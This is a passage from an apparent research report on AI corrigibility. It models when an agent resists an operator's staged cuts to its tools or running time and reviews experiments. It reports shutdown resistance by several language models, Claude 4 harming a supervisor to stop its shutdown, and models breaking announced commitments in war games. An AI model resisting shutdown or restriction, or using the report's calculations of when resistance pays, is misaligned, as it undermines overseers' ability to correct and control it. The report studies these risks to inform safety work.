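The shared reward in these tests penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. It does not reward keeping tools or computing time, so the part of the system that decides whether to ask has no incentive to protect them from scheduled cuts. The underlying policy is fixed, so it does not respond strategically. If that policy came from a capable agent with its own objective, the agent might foresee the cuts and choose its proposed actions accordingly. The theorem would then not apply, because the agent's interests would not be part of the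 potential.

### Several agents

An operator may restrict many agents at once, and a group can behave differently from its members. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all members to wait, and if no member in any equilibrium strictly prefers acting or switching itself off to waiting. When the value of two agents acting together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. They describe this as a knife-edge case because the group can fail to be corrigible under several other ways of combining the values.

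An example constructed here from their formula shows why. Two agents each have μ = 1.5, σ = 2 and β = 1, and their actions are worth an extra 2 if both go ahead. When acting alone, each agent defers, because 1.5 is below the limit of 2. But if one agent acts without asking, the other expects its own action to add 3.5, which is above the limit, so it also acts without asking. The first agent has no reason to change, because it now faces the same choice. Both bypass the operator, even though each would defer if tested alone.

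Cutting off one agent removes the bonus for working together and restores the other's reason to wait. An operator that restricts agents one at a time may therefore meet resistance early and acceptance later, or the reverse if it adds agents along the way. The model has only one round, so it does not show whether the agents would act together to prevent the first cut. In the earlier example of ten copies sharing one agent's capacity, dividing the capacity made resistance less likely. Whether agents resist depends largely on whether their work is worth more together.

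### What imperfect training would leave

A design removes the commitment problem if the agent's decision to accept a cut does not depend on what it expects the operator to do next. A rule against resisting, applied separately in each round, would do this, and so would full indifference to every cut. Having no preference about how long it runs removes the problem for shutdown but not for the loss of a tool. An agent that shares the operator's aims does not need a promise as long as the operator judges well and each side can tell the other what it knows. If an agent defers because it is uncertain, the problem is only postponed until it has learned enough to trust itself. A finite penalty for resisting postpones the problem until the run is long enough for the gains from resisting to outweigh the penalty.

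This assumes that training produces the intended agent. Suppose that in the three-round game training produces an agent that accepts every cut with probability 1 − x, and one that serves its own objective with probability x. An operator that starts cutting in round 1 gains 6 with the intended agent and expects to lose 2.4 with the other, for an average of 6 − 8.4x. Waiting until round 2 yields 3 with either agent, and the binding schedule "cut, hold, cut" yields 4. Cutting from round 1 without a commitment is therefore better than the binding schedule only if x is below about 24 per cent. If successful resistance would lose the operator 1,000 instead of 10, the limit is about 0.3 per cent.

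The operator may not be able to learn which kind of agent it has by watching it accept cuts. If the operator waits, both kinds accept the cuts in rounds 2 and 3, one because of its training and the other because resisting would no longer benefit it. The two behave differently only in round 1, when the agent is strongest and a mistake does the most damage. Training data are also likely to be scarcest for that round, since few developers would repeatedly let a capable agent face a restriction that it had a good chance of defeating.

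## What experiments show about models and people who expect restrictions

The three-round game predicts what an agent that looks ahead will do, but not how often a real agent would behave that way. The experiments below each test one part of the game. They involve students whose bargaining position was about to weaken, language models that expected a shutdown, and models playing the leaders of rival states.

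### People whose odds are about to fall

In 2009, 72 students played a bargaining game for Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future*. The game comes from Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war. Two players share a resource worth 1 in each period. A proposer suggests a division, and a responder accepts it or fights. Whoever wins the fight holds the whole resource for the rest of the game, and fighting reduces each player's payoff by 0.2. The responder wins with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 afterwards. The responder is like an agent whose odds of winning are about to fall, and the proposer is like the operator.

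The odds fell by the same amount for everyone, but the chance that another period would follow was 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the rest. This chance serves as the discount factor. When it is 0.7, fighting in the first period is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2 = 2.13 to the responder. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the proposer gives up the whole resource in that period, so the responder should always fight. When it is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 and an offer of 0.73 is enough to prevent it. Tingley chose the numbers so that neither group would have a reason to fight in a game of only two periods, which meant that students who should fight could see why only by considering a longer future.

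Each student played against the 11 others in the session and then repeated the whole series. The table gives the share of first-period offers that responders rejected.

| Offers counted | Series | Another period likely (0.7) | Another period unlikely (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 54% | 55% |
| All | Second | 63% | 51% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 43% | 24% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 61% | 35% |

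Experienced students rejected generous offers much more often when they expected the game to go on. The difference across all offers was smaller and statistically weaker (p = 0.08). One reason is that proposers in the shorter game were too greedy. In the second series they offered 0.63 on average, which the theory predicts a responder will reject.

The theory also predicts that responders in the longer game will reject every offer and that those in the shorter game will accept any offer of 0.73 or more. The students' choices were not nearly so sharply divided. Some of the 35 per cent may have been rejecting offers of exactly 0.70, which are slightly too low because accepting one is worth 0.77 and fighting is worth 0.80. But if many people fight when accepting would be better for them, an operator needs a wider margin than the equilibrium implies.

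The experiment had no condition in which the odds stayed the same, so it can't fully isolate the commitment problem. Students may have fought more in the longer game partly because fighting lost them a smaller share of the expected total. The two players together lose 0.4 by fighting, which is 28 per cent of that total in the shorter game and 12 per cent in the longer one.

Experience seems to have moved the students closer to the prediction. Tingley looked for the same effect in a separate group, who took part either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Rejections were 9 percentage points more common after the lecture, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have made no difference. If agents also learn to look ahead, testing an inexperienced agent could understate how often it would later resist.

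The proposer could not slow or reduce the fall in the responder's odds, so the result applies best to an operator with a timetable that nobody can change. It doesn't show how people would respond to an operator that adjusts each cut to what they will accept.

### Models told that they will be shut down

Thorstad regards a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

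Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the prompt told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

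A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the prompt also explained how to comply. The models still did not resist when they learned that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped.

A resistance rate of 90 per cent is weak evidence of how strongly a model values staying on. If resisting is easy and carries no penalty, as seems to have been the case here, even a slight preference for finishing the problems is enough to produce that rate. An experimenter could measure how strong the preference is by penalising resistance and raising the penalty until the model accepted the shutdown.

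Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about what the study implies for catastrophic risk. The task was harmless, the evidence comes from one task in one study, clearer instructions removed the resistance, and the problem was largely limited to one of thirteen models. The last point holds only for prompts that told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted almost every time. An operator can't be sure of giving the right instruction for every later restriction.

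In the version of Anthropic's tests that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. It took harmful action against the supervisor before then to make him cancel the plan. The model preempted a cut whose time it knew, but it had not already lost any capacity, and the expected cut was a full shutdown.

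According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's researchers said that they had built scenarios that forced the models "into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. With more options, a model might object or find another way to proceed. The test therefore shows what a model can do when it has no acceptable alternative, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The capacity game has a similar limitation, because its agent can only accept or resist. Letting the agent object and having someone review the decision would change the game and perhaps make it safer.

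### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why the models resisted. Their explanations predict different behaviour when an agent is restricted step by step. The table shows the predictions this report derives from each explanation.

| Explanation | What the agent would do in a series of cuts |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resist shutdown even with no work left, and resist smaller cuts if they make shutdown more likely |
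| Task completion | Resist the loss of anything its task needs, and accept other cuts |
| Ambiguous instructions | Accept every cut once the operator has said clearly which instruction comes first |
| Role-play | Behave differently when the story changes, even if the payoffs stay the same |
| Awareness of being tested | Behave differently when the situation looks more or less real |

The effect of instructions in the Palisade and DeepMind tests is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. Such a drive should not disappear when the prompt explains how to comply, especially if the model expects to be wiped. The tests don't rule out a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions override, or a stronger preference in future models.

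Task completion and ambiguous instructions are hard to separate as explanations for resisting shutdown, because they may describe the same behaviour. An operator that asks a model to solve every problem and then announces a shutdown halfway through has given it two conflicting instructions. A model that has the goal of finishing the task will resist unless the operator has made clear that the shutdown takes priority.

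The capacity game applies even to an agent with no wish to survive, because a task that requires the agent's capacity gives it the same reason to oppose a cut for as long as the task lasts. An operator could weaken that reason by waiting until the task is finished or by telling the agent that an incomplete result is acceptable. If the task has no natural end, the operator can't wait for it to finish.

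An agent that suspects it is being tested could become more or less likely to resist a restriction. In the earlier calculation, suspicion made the agent more willing to accept a cut, because resistance in a test was certain to fail. But a model given easy maths problems and a sudden shutdown notice might think the notice is part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve, which would make it more likely to resist. Different rates of resistance in two tests may therefore reflect different guesses about what the examiner wants.

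An agent can also exceed its permissions without resisting a restriction. Suppose that agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems to find out how the test was scored. The break-in would fit better with trying to complete the task. It would not be evidence of preemption, because the agents would not be trying to prevent a restriction.

### Models playing rival states

The shutdown tests involve one decision about one cut, so they provide little evidence about how models reason over many rounds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

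On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

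The table shows how often each model used ideas that matter in a game of restriction.

| Kind of reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% of games | 62% of games | 71% of games |
| References to credibility | 9.2 per game | 4.1 per game | 6.8 per game |
| Unpredictability as a strategy | 14% of turns | 0% of turns | 29% of turns |

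These models evidently have the concepts needed to doubt an operator's promise. The counts probably overstate how readily the models would use those concepts unprompted, because the simulation required them to assess the opponent's credibility on every turn. It also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the models' talk of unpredictability may have been role-play.

The games also contain apparent examples of preventive reasoning. In every game with a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. But in one passage he quotes, Claude notes that, according to the scenario, the opportunity may not come again. This shows that a model can use the argument when the prompt supplies its main premise. An agent under restriction would instead have to infer from the operator's conduct that its own odds were about to fall.

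Claude's behaviour at low stakes was a poor guide to its behaviour at high stakes. When it chose actions near the bottom of the scale, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, but Claude may instead have changed its plans when the situation became more serious. In either case, an operator should not assume that an agent that has accepted several small cuts will accept a large one.

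Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost every match against the other models, but it won 75 per cent of matches with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. These percentages are based on only 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

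This resembles the earlier result that an agent with a known shutdown date may wait until the last round to confront the operator. However, the deadlines in the simulation decided which state won a dispute, and neither model expected to be shut down. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenario itself may have affected the results. He recommends testing models with and without time limits. For an agent with a published retirement date, the results mean that months of good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it will behave in its final week.

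In 21 games, no model made a concession, although the scale included eight ways of giving ground, from a minor concession to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9 per cent of the time. In Fearon's model of territory, by contrast, the weaker side keeps giving ground because it would gain nothing more by fighting.

Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Role-play could also explain this behaviour, because a model cast as the leader of a superpower may behave as such leaders do in the books it was trained on. The same model might give up a tool without objection when working as an assistant. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a model will accept a partial loss whenever the payoffs favour it.

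Opponents reduced their level of aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. An operator that threatened a full shutdown to get a smaller cut accepted might do no better with models that reasoned this way.

Payne also claims that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, since Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. That evidence is weak, because GPT-5.2 was just as credible in its game against itself, which lasted the full 40 turns.

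### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varies the size, order or announced end of a series of cuts. An experiment to test these would compare a cut made all at once with the same total cut made in steps, with and without a believable stopping point. The participants could be people, language models or both, and resistance could be an abstract choice with stated odds.

Suppose a player starts with 10 units and is paid only for the units it holds at the end. If it were paid every round, a single early cut would reduce its total pay more than the same cut spread over time. The operator removes 6 units, either in one cut or in three cuts of 2. Resisting reduces the player's payoff by 1. If resistance succeeds, the player keeps all 10 units, and if it fails, the player gets none. The probability of success is 0.6 or 0.45 at the start, depending on the condition, and falls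 to 0.3 with 8 units, 0.2 with 6 and 0.1 with 4.

With a *binding end*, the computer running the experiment prevents the operator from cutting below 4 units. With an *open end*, the operator can take everything. The table shows how two kinds of player would respond to the first cut. One looks ahead and expects to lose everything if the end is open. The other considers only the present cut.

| Starting odds | Cuts | End | Player that looks ahead | Player that considers only the present cut |
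|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One of 6 | Binding | Resists | Resists |
| 0.6 | Three of 2 | Binding | Resists | Accepts |
| 0.45 | Three of 2 | Binding | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.45 | Three of 2 | Open | Resists | Accepts |

With a 0.6 chance of success, resisting at the start is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units. A player that knows it will end with 4 units therefore resists, whether the operator takes the 6 units at once or in steps. A player that considers only the present cut accepts, because the first step would leave it with 8 units. If players in this condition resisted less often when the cuts came in small steps, they would be failing to add up the cuts or giving too little weight to the later ones.

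With odds of 0.45, resisting is worth 3.5 units, so a player certain of keeping 4 accepts, while one that expects to lose everything resists. The difference between these two conditions would measure how much a believable end to the cuts is worth to an operator. The full experiment would also include the remaining combinations, such as a single cut with an open end.

In a further condition, the operator could announce that it will stop at 4 units but not be bound to do so. A player with odds of 0.45 should then accept only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that the operator will keep its word. Tingley also asks, about his own game, whether talk alone could solve the commitment problem or whether players need a costlier mechanism. If an announcement lowered resistance as much as a binding limit, the operator could gain by making false promises, at least until players learned from experience.

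The experimenter should assign players to these conditions at random. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) used a laboratory experiment to estimate how a commitment problem affects bargaining, randomly assigning the circumstances that create one. Roughly 60 independent decisions per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Tingley's experiment, where the rates were 35 and 61 per cent. The same chance of detecting a difference between 51 and 63 per cent would require about 270 decisions per condition. Researchers can run one language model thousands of times, but the results describe only that model.

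When the players are language models, the experimenter should choose the wording as carefully as the payoffs. The experimenter should tell the model whether it is meant to maximise its units, and describe acceptance and resistance in neutral terms. The same game could then be presented as a story about states, companies or an AI agent. If resistance changed with the story while the payoffs stayed the same, role-play would be the likely reason.

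An abstract game would show whether a model can reason about a series of cuts to its resources, but not whether it would resist one while working. To test that, researchers could give a model a harmless task in a closed environment and reduce its running time or tools. Some cuts should remove things the task needs, some should remove things it doesn't, and some should come only after the task is finished. A model that resists only when it still needs what was removed is probably trying to complete its task. Resistance after the task is finished, despite clear instructions to accept cuts, would be much better evidence of self-preservation.
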